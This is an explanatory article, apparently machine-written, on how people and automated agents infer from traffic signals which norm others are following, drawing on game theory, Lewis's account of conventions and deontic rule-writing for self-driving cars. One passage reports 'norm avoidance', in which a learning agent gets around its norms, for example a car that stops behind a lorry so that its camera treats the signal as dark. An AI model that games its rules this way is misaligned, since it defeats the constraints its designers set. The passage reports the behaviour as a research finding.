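# Norm-enactment inference: how agents tell from signals which norm others are following

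## Norms, signals and what has to be inferred

Norm-enactment inference means working out from observation which norm another agent is following. The agents may be people, automated vehicles or software. The problem arises when two agents could collide or block each other and neither can ask what the other intends. The term is not standard, but the problem is old, and game theorists, philosophers, road-safety researchers and computer scientists have each studied parts of it under different names.

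Road traffic supplies the clearest cases. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "space-sharing conflict" for a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users will soon want the same patch of road at the same time. A crash need not be imminent, but someone has to go first, and each road user has to judge what the others will do.

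### Two encounters

A driver comes to a crossroads, faces a steady red light, and sees a car on the crossing road that is not slowing. The norm that best fits these signals is that traffic facing red waits and traffic facing green goes without stopping. Other rules also apply to red lights. At a flashing red in the United States, a driver stops and then proceeds when the way is clear, and in many parts of North America drivers may turn right at a steady red after stopping and giving way. If she acts on "stop, then go" while the other driver is acting on "go on green", she pulls out in front of someone who has no reason to expect her. The opposite mistake, waiting at a light that has stuck on red, is less serious because it mostly annoys the drivers behind her.

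A pedestrian is waiting at a crossing that has no light, and an approaching car begins to slow some thirty metres away. The driver may be following the norm that cars give way to people waiting to cross. He may instead be obeying a lower speed limit that starts there, or giving way to a van that the pedestrian cannot see, and not have noticed her at all. At first, she cannot tell these cases apart by watching the car. She will step into the path of a moving car if she wrongly concludes that he is yielding to her, and they will both wait if he is yielding but she thinks he is only being careful.

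This mistake can be fatal. Markkula and colleagues cite crash research that identified one driver's assumption that another would yield as a key contributor to fatal crashes at intersections.

### Norms, conventions and enactment

A norm is a rule, shared in a group, about how to act in a situation and what to expect of others in it. Setman and Kelly (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stress that such rules can influence behaviour whether or not anyone has codified them. No law fixes how close to stand to someone in conversation, as one does for which side of the road to drive on, yet people notice quickly when a stranger stands too close or too far away.

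Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, argues that norms exist only as long as people collectively believe they do. She says people follow social norms because they think others follow them and think that others believe everyone should. Someone who stops paying dues can reasonably give the excuse that nobody else pays, but "everyone was doing it" does not excuse breaking a moral norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry credits a related idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who treated norms as clusters of self-fulfilling expectations. Anyone who predicts a stranger's conduct from a social norm is therefore also guessing what the stranger expects of everybody else.

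A convention is a norm that solves a coordination problem and could have been different. Driving on the right works because the people nearby do it too, and driving on the left would work equally well. Using red for "wait" is also a convention. Giving way to pedestrians is less purely conventional, because drivers' and pedestrians' interests only partly coincide, and a driver in a hurry would often prefer not to stop.

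A norm enactment occurs when an agent acts on a particular norm in a particular encounter. The distinction between a norm and its enactment matters in practice because a norm does not protect anyone in an encounter if nobody there is acting on it. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) models encounters between cars as repeated games, in which a player's expected payoff depends on the norm it uses, its role in the encounter and the norms the other players use.

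### Signals and cues

An agent cannot see a norm directly, so it has to infer from signals which norm another agent is enacting. A signal is anything observable that the agent uses for this inference. An association is the agent's link between a signal and a norm. A programmer may have written it in, or the agent may have learned it.

An explicit signal, such as a traffic light, a horn or a hand wave, serves to inform. An implicit signal is behaviour that serves the agent's own movement and also informs others, such as braking early. Markkula and colleagues distinguish the two by their effects when road users communicate. Both kinds of communication give others something to interpret, but only implicit communication also alters the road user's own movement or perception. The distinction doesn't depend on intention. A car that decelerates gives information about where it will be in three seconds,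 whether or not its driver means it to.

Biologists use the word "signal" more strictly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes John Maynard Smith and David Harper, who define a signal as an act or structure that changes the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of this effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. They contrast it with a cue, which is informative by accident. A wolf can tell from an injured deer's limp that the deer will be easy prey, but the limp did not evolve to inform wolves. The entry adds that one could revise the definition to include learned or deliberate signals. The revised definition would cover traffic lights, which engineers design to inform.

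A driver who slows down gives a pedestrian a cue if he is braking for a bend, but sends her a signal if he brakes sooner than he needs to so that she will see it. She may not be able to tell the two apart. Cartmill compares the biologists' distinction with one that the sociologist Erving Goffman drew between the expression a person "gives", using symbols on purpose, and the expression he "gives off", often without being aware of it.

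The difference matters to the pedestrian because if the driver is braking early for her benefit, he has seen her, and that is a good part of what she wants to know. If the braking serves only the car's own movement, he may not have seen her. Even a driver who is willing to stop may move in ways that are hard to read. In their review of the field, *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023) note that a slow approach by a yielding vehicle can hinder pedestrians' understanding.

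Showing that something is a signal does not establish what it means. *John Maynard Smith's notion of animal signals* points out that the biological definition does not specify what determines a signal's content. In the two encounters, that content has to come from the association.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

An observer might want to know whether a norm exists, whether it applies here, whether this agent is acting on it, and whether the agent will keep to it. In most encounters the answers agree, and people don't separate the questions. The answers differ when a driver who knows the red-light rule runs the light, because the norm exists and applies but the driver isn't acting on it.

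The norm against running a red light still exists when a driver breaks it, and he would be indignant if the cross traffic did the same to him. The law makes this norm easy to identify, but a newcomer to a group may have no such help. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, observe that many computer implementations of norms assume that agents receive the complete set of norms as soon as they join. Without that assumption, a newcomer must identify the norms from what others do or risk breaking them unwittingly.

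Oren and Meneguzzi write a norm as an obligation or a prohibition together with a context, the circumstances in which it holds. Agents must use perception to decide whether the context holds, and their perceptions can differ. In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020), a norm applies to an agent when the norm's "if" part matches the agent's current view of its surroundings, which is generally partial. Two agents can therefore hold the same norm and disagree about whom it favours.

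In *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) produced this disagreement in a computer model. Two simulated cars started at equal distances from an intersection with stop signs, under the rule "first come, first go". In one run, each car estimated on stopping that the other was closer to the intersection. Both followed the rule, so each gave the other priority and neither moved. The model is simplified to two cars on crossing paths, so the run shows how a deadlock can arise but is weak evidence of how often real drivers end up in one.

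The driver who runs the light is still not enacting the norm, and no amount of evidence about his beliefs would show that. *Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on how language models cope with norms, makes a related distinction in one of its prompts. The model has to infer what another agent believes a hidden norm to be, then judge separately whether that agent is teaching the norm to others and whether it is enforcing it. A man can believe in the red-light rule, teach it to his children, shout at people who break it, and still run a red light when he is late.

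An agent who is enacting a norm may stop keeping to it seconds later. Suppose a driver brakes for a red light, looks both ways, and then rolls through. An observer who concluded as he braked that he was enacting the norm would have been right, but would have been wrong to predict that he would wait for green. Bicchieri describes learned norms as default rules, which people apply more or less automatically to typical situations until conforming becomes evidently too burdensome. If so, lapses should cluster where waiting is most burdensome, for instance at a long red on an empty road.

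### What a light and a slowing car leave open

A red light is a signal from a third party that applies to everyone who approaches it. A driver who sees red can also assume that the crossing road has green. Game theorists call this pattern a correlated equilibrium, meaning that each driver does best by following their own signal if the others follow theirs. When a driver slows down for a pedestrian, the signal comes from the driver and gives information only about that driver, so a pedestrian who steps out because the nearest car has stopped still doesn't know whether the car in the next lane will stop.

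A working red light makes it almost certain that a norm exists and applies, but it is no evidence that the approaching driver intends to stop. A slowing car is direct evidence about its driver, but fairly poor evidence about which rule, if any, is behind the braking. Experienced pedestrians use both signals where they can, and check that the traffic is stopping before they walk on green.

Schumann and colleagues mark the same difference in their vocabulary. They class traffic lights with stop signs and lane markings as "deontic cues", which support shared expectations about how one should behave, and keep them apart from explicit communication between drivers. (These are not cues in the biologists' sense, since informing people is what they are for.)

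Slowing down is harder to fake than a wave or a lamp. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the term "index signal" for a signal that is nearly impossible to counterfeit because it depends on the sender's physical characteristics. Braking comes close to this, because a car that has dropped to walking pace can stop within a short distance, even if its driver has not yet decided to. The driver can still accelerate instead.

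### From signal to action

An agent takes four steps to get from a signal to a sensible action. It notices the signal, recalls what the signal is associated with, weighs the candidate norms (those that would explain what it has observed) and chooses a response. The steps are worth distinguishing because each can fail while the others work, even though people merge them in a fraction of a second and a computer program may not have a separate component for each.

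**Noticing.** Markkula and colleagues describe a pedestrian who walks towards the road and has not seen an approaching car. The driver can see that she is absorbed in a phone and may consider the conflict obvious, but for her there is no conflict. Her knowledge of the rules of the road can't help her until she sees the car.

An observer can see a signal clearly and still recall the wrong norm. Flashing headlights are the standard example. In the field studies that Markkula and colleagues collected, drivers flashed their headlights to let someone else go first, to announce that they would go first, and to get a slower car ahead to speed up or make room. A driver who has learned only that a flash means "after you" will eventually turn across the path of someone who meant to go first.

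To **weigh** the candidate norms, the agent considers how well each one explains the evidence and how likely it was to begin with. Bayesian updating does this numerically. More observation usually helps. *NormGym* (2026) is a test environment where a newcomer has to infer a hidden norm. Other agents' compliance narrows the candidates, and sanctions, the visible penalties for breaking the norm, give more direct evidence. The typical failure is dropping a candidate too early. Schumann and colleagues cite a study in which people mistook another road user's cautious approach for yielding, assigned themselves priority and moved aggressively. A driver who is being cautious and one who is yielding would both slow down, so people could not tell which it was from the slowing alone.

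An agent can weigh the evidence reasonably and still choose an action that it cannot safely reverse if its inference is wrong. To study misleading signals, Schumann and colleagues programmed one car to signal that it would yield while holding a constant speed. In one run, a second car, which was four metres closer to the junction, responded to the signal by accelerating lightly. The signalling car did not brake, as it would have needed to do to yield, and the model's estimate of the collision risk rose. The second car braked 1.4 seconds after deciding to go, too late to avoid the crash. Collisions occurred mostly when the second car's initial lead was between roughly 3.5 and 5.5 metres. With a larger lead it cleared the junction first, and with a smaller one its risk estimate rose early enough for it to stop. A safe response is an action whose outcome is acceptable even if the other agent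 is not enacting the most likely candidate norm. Waiting until the signalling car had visibly begun to brake would probably have been a safe response, with only a short delay.

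## How a shared signal such as a traffic light coordinates strangers

Two drivers who have never met can cross at the same junction without slowing down, provided both have learned what its light means. Game theorists explain this with the game of chicken. Two cars approach an intersection on crossing roads, and each driver chooses to stop or go without knowing what the other has chosen. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, works through a whole family of such games. In one member of the family, a driver's payoffs are:

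| | Other driver stops | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver stops | 3 | 1 |
| Driver goes | 4 | 0 |

The other driver's payoffs follow the same table with the roles swapped. Each driver does best by going while the other stops, and worst if both go and crash. The least realistic payoff is the 3 for both stopping, since the two drivers still have to settle who goes first. In *Social norms as choreography*, Gintis (2010) imagines a town with no norm for crossings, where both drivers stop and wait for each other, and traffic barely moves. In the table, this outcome still has a higher payoff than stopping while the other driver goes.

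### Two cars and no light

Suppose a driver thinks the other driver will stop with probability p. If she stops, her average payoff is 3p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 2p. If she goes, it is 4p. The two payoffs are equal at p = 1/2, so she should go if p is higher than that and stop if it is lower.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has three. In two of them, one driver goes and the other stops, which works well, but strangers have no way to agree on who does which. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each driver stops at random half the time. Neither can do better by changing strategy, because stopping and going both have an average payoff of 2 against someone who stops half the time. All four outcomes are equally likely, so the cars collide in a quarter of encounters.

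### Adding a light

With a traffic light, one road has green while the other has red, and each road gets green half the time. If both drivers obey, the one with green goes and gets 4 while the other waits and gets 1. Each driver averages 2.5, and they never collide.

Neither driver gains by disobeying. A driver who sees green can infer that the other sees red and will stop, so she gets 4 by going and 3 by stopping. A driver who sees red can infer that the other will go, so she gets 1 by stopping and 0 by going. She would have preferred the green, but she has no reason to go. With these payoffs, the light works without police. Gintis is more cautious, and his version of the rule includes the conditions that the lights change quickly and that surveillance is good enough to remove any incentive to cheat.

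The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A device picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and shows each player only their own part of it. Obeying is a correlated equilibrium if the following holds for every player, every action s that the device might show that player, and every alternative action t:

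Σ p(s, r) × [u(s, r) − u(t, r)] ≥ 0

The sum runs over every combination of signals r that the device might show the other players. The term p(s, r) is the probability that the device shows s to this player and r to the others, and u is this player's payoff. The condition means that no player who has seen her own signal can expect to gain by ignoring it while the others obey theirs.

This calculation is a simple case of norm-enactment inference. The driver assumes the other driver is enacting the rule, uses the light to get a posterior probability for what he will do, and then picks her best action. The drivers do better than in the mixed equilibrium because their actions are linked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) entry explains that players in a mixed Nash equilibrium act independently, whereas a common randomizing device lets them match their choices.

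For the two cars, the inequalities reduce to comparing probabilities. A driver who runs a red light loses 1 if the other driver has green and gains 1 if the other driver also has red, so obeying red is rational only if "red for me, green for you" is at least as likely as "red for both". Similarly, obeying green is rational only if "green for me, red for you" is at least as likely as "green for both".

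### A light that sometimes stops everyone

Suppose the light shows red to both roads with probability b and otherwise shows green to just one, with each road equally likely to get it. Each driver then sees green with probability (1 − b)/2 and red with probability (1 + b)/2. If a driver sees red, the probability that the other driver also sees red is b divided by (1 + b)/2, or 2b/(1 + b).

She should go if the other driver is more likely than not to stop. If he obeys the light, this is true when 2b/(1 + b) > 1/2, or b > 1/3. When b is 1/2, for instance, a driver on red believes the other is also on red with probability 2/3. Her expected payoff is then 8/3 from going and 7/3 from stopping, so she does better by running the light. If both drivers reason this way, obeying the light is no longer an equilibrium.

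Below the limit, showing red to both does some good. The average payoff is 3b + 2.5(1 − b), or 2.5 + b/2, which rises to about 2.67 when b is 1/3. This gain depends on the generous 3 for both stopping. (Real traffic lights often do show red in all directions for a second or so between phases, but engineers do that to let the junction clear.)

The limit on b falls as the temptation to go rises. Puelma Touzel writes L for the extra payoff from going rather than stopping when the other driver stops, which is 1 in the table. Obeying red is rational as long as b is at most 1/(1 + 2L). At L = 2, the top of the range he considers, the limit is one fifth. The light is also most valuable at L = 2, with a payoff about 1.8 times that of the mixed equilibrium.

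A crash is much worse on a real road than in the table, where it is only slightly worse than waiting. Suppose its payoff is −98 instead. A driver on red now risks losing 99 to gain 1, and obeying red stays rational until b reaches about 98%. Green becomes harder to act on than red, because a driver on green should go only if she is at least 99% sure that the other driver will stop. This fits ordinary experience better than the one-third limit does. Few drivers at a red light consider the chance that the other road also has red, but many glance sideways on green. If they see something worrying, they have to choose a safe response.

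### Why the light does not fix its own meaning

This arithmetic would be the same if another colour meant stop. *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria* (Morsky and Akçay, 2019) bases its theory on this point, treating norms as beliefs about events that have no inherent meaning but that people can interpret as guides to what to do and what to expect of others. In *How superstitions spread* (2019), a University of Pennsylvania account of the work, Akçay imagines a cyclist who comes to an intersection and sees a black cat instead of a traffic light. Although the cat has nothing to do with the traffic, the superstition benefits all the cyclists if this one takes the cat as a reason to stop and those on the other road take it as a reason to go.

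Puelma Touzel restates the theory in the notation that computer scientists use for learning agents. A norm pairs a prescription, which specifies how the agent should act on each signal, with a description, which specifies how the other agent will act on each signal. With two signals and two actions, there are four policies: follow the light, do the opposite, always stop, and always go. The prescription and the description can each be any of these four, which makes 16 norms.

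Morsky and Akçay call a norm rational if someone who believes its description can do no better than follow its prescription. An agent whose norm is not rational ignores the signal and plays the best Nash strategy instead. They call a norm consistent if its prescription is still a best reply when the other agent acts on the same norm, so that experience confirms the belief. They prove that only a consistent norm can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that other norms cannot displace it once it is common.

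In his worked case, Puelma Touzel counts 12 of the 16 norms as rational and rejects only the four that prescribe always stopping. The count is hard to square with the definition. Someone who believes that the other driver always goes does best by always stopping, so at least one of the rejected norms passes. With the payoffs above and b below one third, the definition leaves just four rational norms, one for each description:

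- follow the light, believing that others follow it;
- do the opposite, believing that others do the opposite;
- always go, believing that others always stop;
- always stop, believing that others always go.

Drivers will behave as they expect each other to only if they all expect others to follow the light or all expect others to do the opposite. If two drivers both believe that others always stop, both will go and crash. If both believe that others always go, both will stop and wait.

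Doing the opposite means going on red and stopping on green. If the light always shows exactly one green, this works just as well as following it. The driver on red goes, the driver on green waits, and their average payoff is again 2.5. The trouble starts when two drivers read the light differently:

| | Other driver follows the light | Other driver does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Driver follows the light | 2.5 | 1.5 |
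| Driver does the opposite | 1.5 | 2.5 |

When someone who follows the light meets someone who does the opposite, both go half the time and both stop the other half. Each gets 1.5 on average, less than the 2 they would get in the mixed equilibrium with no light, and they crash twice as often.

A light that sometimes shows red to both roads favours one reading, because followers then both stop, whereas drivers who do the opposite both go and collide. When b is one fifth, followers average 2.6 and drivers who do the opposite average 2. But for any b up to one third, doing the opposite is still the best reply to others who do it. The signal can therefore make one association more rewarding without ruling out the other, and which one a population ends up with depends on its history of learning.

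### Lewis on conventions and signals

The choice between the two readings is a coordination problem of the sort the philosopher David Lewis analysed in *Convention* (1969). He defined a convention as a regularity in people's behaviour in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and each wants everyone to conform as long as nearly everyone does. There must also be an alternative regularity that each would have wanted everyone to follow if nearly everyone had been following it. All of this must be common knowledge in the population. Lewis later allowed occasional exceptions.

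Reading red as "stop" fits this definition well, because each driver wants others to share her reading and the reverse reading would have worked equally well. The act of crossing fits less well, because a driver waiting at red would prefer the other driver not to conform, which breaks Lewis's condition. She gets 1 if he goes on green, as the rule prescribes, but would get 3 if he stopped too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the economist Robert Sugden used a version of chicken to argue that some conventions do not solve coordination problems at all. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf proposed treating conventions as correlated equilibria, which would make stopping and going by the traffic light a convention.

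Lewis also used conventions to explain how signals get their meaning. In his signalling problems, a communicator sees which state of affairs holds, and an audience has to act without seeing it. The communicator has a plan that assigns a signal to each state, and the audience has a plan that assigns an action to each signal. The two plans form a signalling system if together they lead the audience to do the right thing in every state. His best-known example is Paul Revere's ride, with one lantern in the church tower if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. The reverse code would have worked just as well if the man in the tower and the rider had both used it.

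Lewis explains what determines a signal's content, which the biological definition left out. For Lewis, a signal means what it does because of its place in the system that people are using. A traffic light is slightly more complicated because it signals to drivers on each road, and their plans have to fit each other's as well as the timing of the lights.

Lewis thought that conventions would tend to become norms. Once people expect and want a driver to conform, and conforming also suits her, others will think she ought to conform and will reproach or distrust her if she does not. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, and that a group could in principle keep following one of Lewis's conventions without anyone regarding it as a norm or punishing people who broke it.

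### Gintis and the norm as choreographer

Gintis argues that a norm serves as the correlating device in a correlated equilibrium. He calls such a device a choreographer because it assigns each player a move that fits everyone else's. He imagines a town that needs only simple norms while traffic is light. Everyone drives on the right, and the first car to reach a crossing goes first. If two arrive together, the car with the other on its left goes first. As traffic builds up, the town might give north–south cars priority, but then drivers going east or west may never get across. Traffic lights solve this by alternating the right of way, and they can give more green time to the busier road.

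The order in which people arrive can also serve as a shared signal. Gintis's other example is a contest over territory, in which each side can fight or retreat. Suppose the territory is worth 2 and an injury is worth −4. With nothing to tell the rivals apart, each fights half the time in equilibrium, and their average payoff is 0.5. If they share a norm that whoever got there first fights and the newcomer retreats, nobody gets hurt and the average rises to 1. A newcomer who fought anyway would expect a payoff of −1, compared with 0 for retreating. Drivers use the same signal at a junction where the first car to stop goes first.

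Gintis says the theory assumes that the players have a common prior, meaning that they start with the same probabilities for the states that the choreographer responds to. If they disagree fundamentally about how their society works, he writes, they "do not dance to a choreographer's instructions". Two drivers have this problem on a small scale if one thinks the traffic light is broken and the other thinks it is working.

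The theory also assumes that the choreographer has all the players' relevant information. A traffic light has no information about whether a driver is late for a job interview. Suppose a light shows red to both roads a fifth of the time, and a late driver gets a private bonus for getting through ahead of someone who has stopped. When she sees red, there is a one in three chance that the other driver has red too. If her bonus is more than 1, self-interest favors going over stopping. Gintis argues that such a norm can survive only if people are disposed to follow it even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off, and that this disposition must be stronger than their private reasons for breaking it. He thinks this is why social norms so often come with moral feelings.

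### Do drivers need common knowledge?

Lewis's requirement of common knowledge is the most disputed part of his account. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor will be late. Each student may know this but think nobody else does, until one of them announces it and makes it common knowledge.

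The argument for requiring common knowledge starts from a regress. The entry describes a couple, Liz and Robert, who have lost each other in a department store. Robert should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will go there, and she will go only if she is confident enough that he will. He therefore needs a view about what she expects him to do, then about what she thinks he expects her to do, and so on. Common knowledge that both will go to the second floor settles all of these expectations at once.

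The same entry gives the example of a pedestrian who doesn't notice a red light, crosses, and holds up the cars. The entry attributes this to a breakdown in common knowledge. The example is weaker than the regress because the pedestrian didn't know the light was red, so coordination would have failed even if it required only mutual knowledge.

Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, objects that the common knowledge requirement is too strong for real societies. He uses the formal theory of knowledge that Aumann and others developed to argue that it is almost impossible for anything to become common knowledge in a large society. Millions of drivers do coordinate at traffic lights, so either they have common knowledge, which the theory makes nearly unattainable, or they coordinate without it.

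Ariel Rubinstein's Email Game is a serious reply to this. Two players would gain by acting together in some circumstances but not in others, and their computers exchange automatic confirmations that the circumstances are right. Each message has a small chance of getting lost. However many confirmations get through, the players never quite reach common knowledge, and Rubinstein showed that rational players will not risk acting together. This suggests that coming close to common knowledge is not enough for coordination. Binmore answers that the result depends entirely on an unnecessary simplifying assumption.

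Lewis's defenders can also question whether the objection applies to his view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robin Cubitt and Sugden argue that Lewis's concept of common knowledge is radically different from the later formal versions, although other scholars play down the difference. If Cubitt and Sugden are right, a proof that Aumann's kind of common knowledge is unattainable does not show that Lewis's kind is. Other theorists have weakened the idea to approximate common knowledge or common belief, for situations where the strict version seems impossible.

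The payoffs for the two cars suggest that drivers at a light can coordinate without meeting all of Lewis's conditions. A driver on green needs to be confident enough that the other driver will stop. Years of watching cars stop at red lights give her that confidence, so she does not need a view about what he thinks she thinks. She also does not need to know that the colours could have been reversed. The philosopher Tyler Burge made a similar point about language. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that their way of speaking is still conventional.

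Higher-order beliefs matter more when each person's action depends on what they expect the other to do. At a crossing without a light, a driver may brake only if he thinks the pedestrian is about to step out, and she may step out only if she thinks he will brake. Her experience with other drivers helps her less, because this driver is waiting to see what she does.

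## Writing the meaning of signals into an agent by hand

People learn what a red light means from their parents, driving lessons and the traffic around them. A programmer can give an automated car the same association, but must write down much that a human driver takes for granted. The programmer has to specify a condition the car can detect, an instruction that applies while the condition holds, and a list of exceptions.

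Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties, has a notation for norms. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) writes O(p | q) for "p is obligatory if q is true", and uses F for forbidden and P for permitted. Each can be defined from the others, since forbidding something is the same as making its opposite obligatory, and an action is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it.

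These are regulative norms, which tell an agent what to do. Constitutive norms classify things. The philosopher John Searle described them as building institutional facts out of brute ones. In Alcaraz's example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing, unless the person is the manager. Similarly, a red lamp is only a coloured light until a constitutive norm makes it count as an order to stop. The regulative norm can then refer to orders to stop without mentioning lamps.

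### The red-light rule, written out

The simplest version has one rule of each kind:

- A steady red lamp facing the car's lane counts as a stop order.
- F(cross the stop line | stop order).

The rule forbids crossing the line, so a car already halfway across the junction when the lamp changes can drive clear. If the rule were "Stop when ordered to stop", that car would halt in the middle. The stop order also lapses as soon as the lamp no longer shows red, which is correct if the light has turned green but dangerous if the power has failed.

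The designer can cover a power failure by making a dark signal count as a stop sign on every approach. A lamp stuck on red is harder to handle because it looks like a working one. The car would have to time it, and the designer would have to decide how long the light must stay red before the car treats it as broken.

An approaching ambulance adds a reason to wait even on green. If the ambulance is behind a car at a red light, the designer also needs to know whether local law lets the car edge over the line to make room. A police officer directing traffic overrides the lamp both ways, holding cars back on green and waving them through on red. Leaving aside the ambulance behind, the rule now looks like this:

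- A steady red lamp facing the car's lane counts as a stop order, if the signal is working and no officer is directing traffic.
- A dark signal counts as a stop sign on every approach, if no officer is directing traffic.
- An officer's raised palm counts as a stop order.
- An officer's beckoning hand counts as a go order.
- An approaching siren with flashing lights counts as an order to keep clear.
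- F(cross the stop line | stop order).
- O(stop, then take turns | stop sign).
- O(proceed when the way is clear | go order).
- F(cross the stop line | order to keep clear), unless an officer is beckoning.

The rules have grown from two lines to nine, but the prohibition on crossing the stop line after a stop order has not changed. The designer only had to revise what counts as a stop order and add rules for the new kinds of order. A designer who had written "do not cross on red" as a single rule would have had to change that rule for every exception.

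Nine lines are still shorter than a list of every case. Three lamp states, a siren or none, and an officer who is absent, beckoning or holding traffic back make 18 combinations, and adding a stuck red light as a fourth lamp state makes 24. Writing the rules is also easier than recognizing the signals, which requires software that can tell a raised palm from a beckoning hand, and an officer from a man in a yellow jacket.

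### Exceptions to exceptions

When an officer waves a car through on red, the red-light norm and the officer's signal conflict. Alcaraz describes two ways to interpret such a conflict. Under the first, the norm still applies and the car violates it, even if it had good reason to. Under the second, the officer's signal creates an exception, so the norm is "defeated" and there is no violation. An agent that loses points for each violation would have a reason to ignore the officer under the first interpretation.

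Exceptions can have exceptions. Alcaraz handles these with a method from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which treats reasons as arguments that attack one another. Suppose a car is facing a red light and someone in the road waves it on. The first argument is that the car must wait because the light is red. The second is that an officer is waving the car on, so the light does not bind it, which attacks the first. The third is that the person waving is not an officer, which attacks the second. Nothing attacks the third argument, so the car accepts it and rejects the second. The first argument then holds again, and the car must wait.

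The method depends on someone having thought of the arguments. Alcaraz warns that finding what suspends a norm, and what brings it back, may be harder than writing the norm, and he proposes an algorithm that extracts these reasons from records of behaviour. He also describes a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which a learning agent finds ways around its norms. In some of his tests, the agent can create the circumstance that suspends the norm. For example, a car allowed to treat a signal as dark whenever its camera sees no lit lamp could gain by stopping where a lorry blocks its view.

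### What a written rule adds to examples

A designer can also combine a written rule with examples of good driving. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) does this by giving every possible next situation a number from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (fully permitted). In its introductory example of a car at a red light, waiting longer gets 1, driving off once the light is green gets 0.9, and driving through on red gets 0.6.

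The rule "if the light is red, do not move" is obligatory if every permitted next situation obeys it. For each situation, the program subtracts the permission from 1, adds 1 if the situation obeys the rule, and caps the result at 1. The three results are 1, 1 and 0.4. The rule holds to the degree of the lowest result, which is 0.4. Training lowers the permission for driving through on red, which raises that figure.

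Sulc then simulates a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. Drivers follow a norm that the program is not given. They enter the crosswalk only when the light is green, no emergency vehicle is around and no pedestrian is closer than three metres, and they never stop on it. The program learns from 300 of these drivers in each run. In the examples, pedestrians cross only on red, so no driver faces a green light with a pedestrian close by. Of the 216 situations in which a car has a move to make, about 81 never occur.

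A classifier trained on these examples alone never flagged a car that entered the crosswalk on green with a pedestrian on it. In everything it had learned from, green went with driving on. The expert's written rule was that a car must never be on the crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it. Sulc tested the rule in two ways, along with a lookup table that permits only the moves in the examples:

| | Flags entry with a pedestrian on the crosswalk | Flags entry with a pedestrian 1–2 m away | Wrongly flags lawful waiting | Wrongly flags lawful drivers |
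|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Examples only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Examples, then the rule as a filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Examples and the rule in training | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

The filter corrected only the dangerous mistake. It forbade the car to drive at the pedestrian, but the program also classified waiting as forbidden because no driver in the examples had ever waited at a green light. This left the car without a lawful move. The version in the last row also had to satisfy a second condition, that some move is always permitted. From this condition, the program could derive without an example that a car must be allowed to wait if it may not enter.

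The expert's rule covered only pedestrians on the crosswalk, while the drivers' norm also protected those up to three metres away. Training with the rule extended it to some of the nearer cases, but the 29% is an average over five runs that varied widely. Sulc calls his case studies illustrations and says simpler methods do as well on most of the tasks. The experiment gives good reason to write down rules for dangerous situations that careful drivers rarely get into, but it is much weaker evidence that a program will extend those rules sensibly by itself.

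### Three cars and no sign

Written rules can also fail when every driver obeys them. *Governance in Adaptive Normative Multiagent Systems for the Internet of Smart Things* (Viana, Caetano et al., 2018) describes three automated cars that reach an unsigned intersection in Brazil at the same time. A pink car and a yellow car are both going straight, and the yellow car is coming from the pink car's right. A red car is coming towards the pink car and is about to turn left.

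Article 29 of the Brazilian traffic code gives priority to vehicles on a main road and to those already on a roundabout. Otherwise, the vehicle coming from the right goes first. The pink car therefore waits for the yellow one, and the yellow car waits for the red one, which is on its right. The red car has no car on its right, so Article 29 does not require it to wait.

But the red car is turning, so it also comes under Article 38, which requires a turning driver to yield to oncoming vehicles on the road she is leaving. The pink car is oncoming, so the red car waits for it, and all three are stuck. Article 38 adds that turning drivers must respect the priorities in Article 29, but this doesn't help, because neither the pink car nor the red one is on the other's right. The rules settle who goes first in each pair of cars, but together they make each car wait for another.

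Viana and colleagues conclude that the code does not cover the case. They get the cars moving by giving them different attitudes to norms, whereas human drivers usually settle the matter with a wave. The pink car obeys because it considers the punishment, the red car obeys and then pursues its own goals if it can, and the yellow car ignores the norms. The yellow car goes first and the others let it. This works because exactly one car ignores the norms. If none did, no car would move, and if two did, they might collide. A tie-breaking rule would be safer, provided all three cars had the same one.

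### Norms that a program writes

A designer can have a program write the norms. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, a norm pairs a precondition with a list of prohibited actions for each role in the encounter. When two cars collide in simulated traffic, the program uses their situation one step earlier as the precondition and records that both took the action "go".

It generates four norms from this one collision. One forbids "go" to neither car, one to the car on the left, one to the car on the right, and one to both. The second amounts to "give way to the right", since the car on the left has the other car on its right. The program assigns each norm to a quarter of the cars and scores a collision 0, a safe stop 0.7 and moving forward 1.

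If every car gives way to the right, a car that is equally often on either side scores 0.85 on average. The score is the same if every car gives way to the left. But if one car gives way to the right and the other to the left, they both stop half the time and collide the other half, and each averages 0.35. Either convention works as long as the drivers share it, as with the colours of a traffic light.

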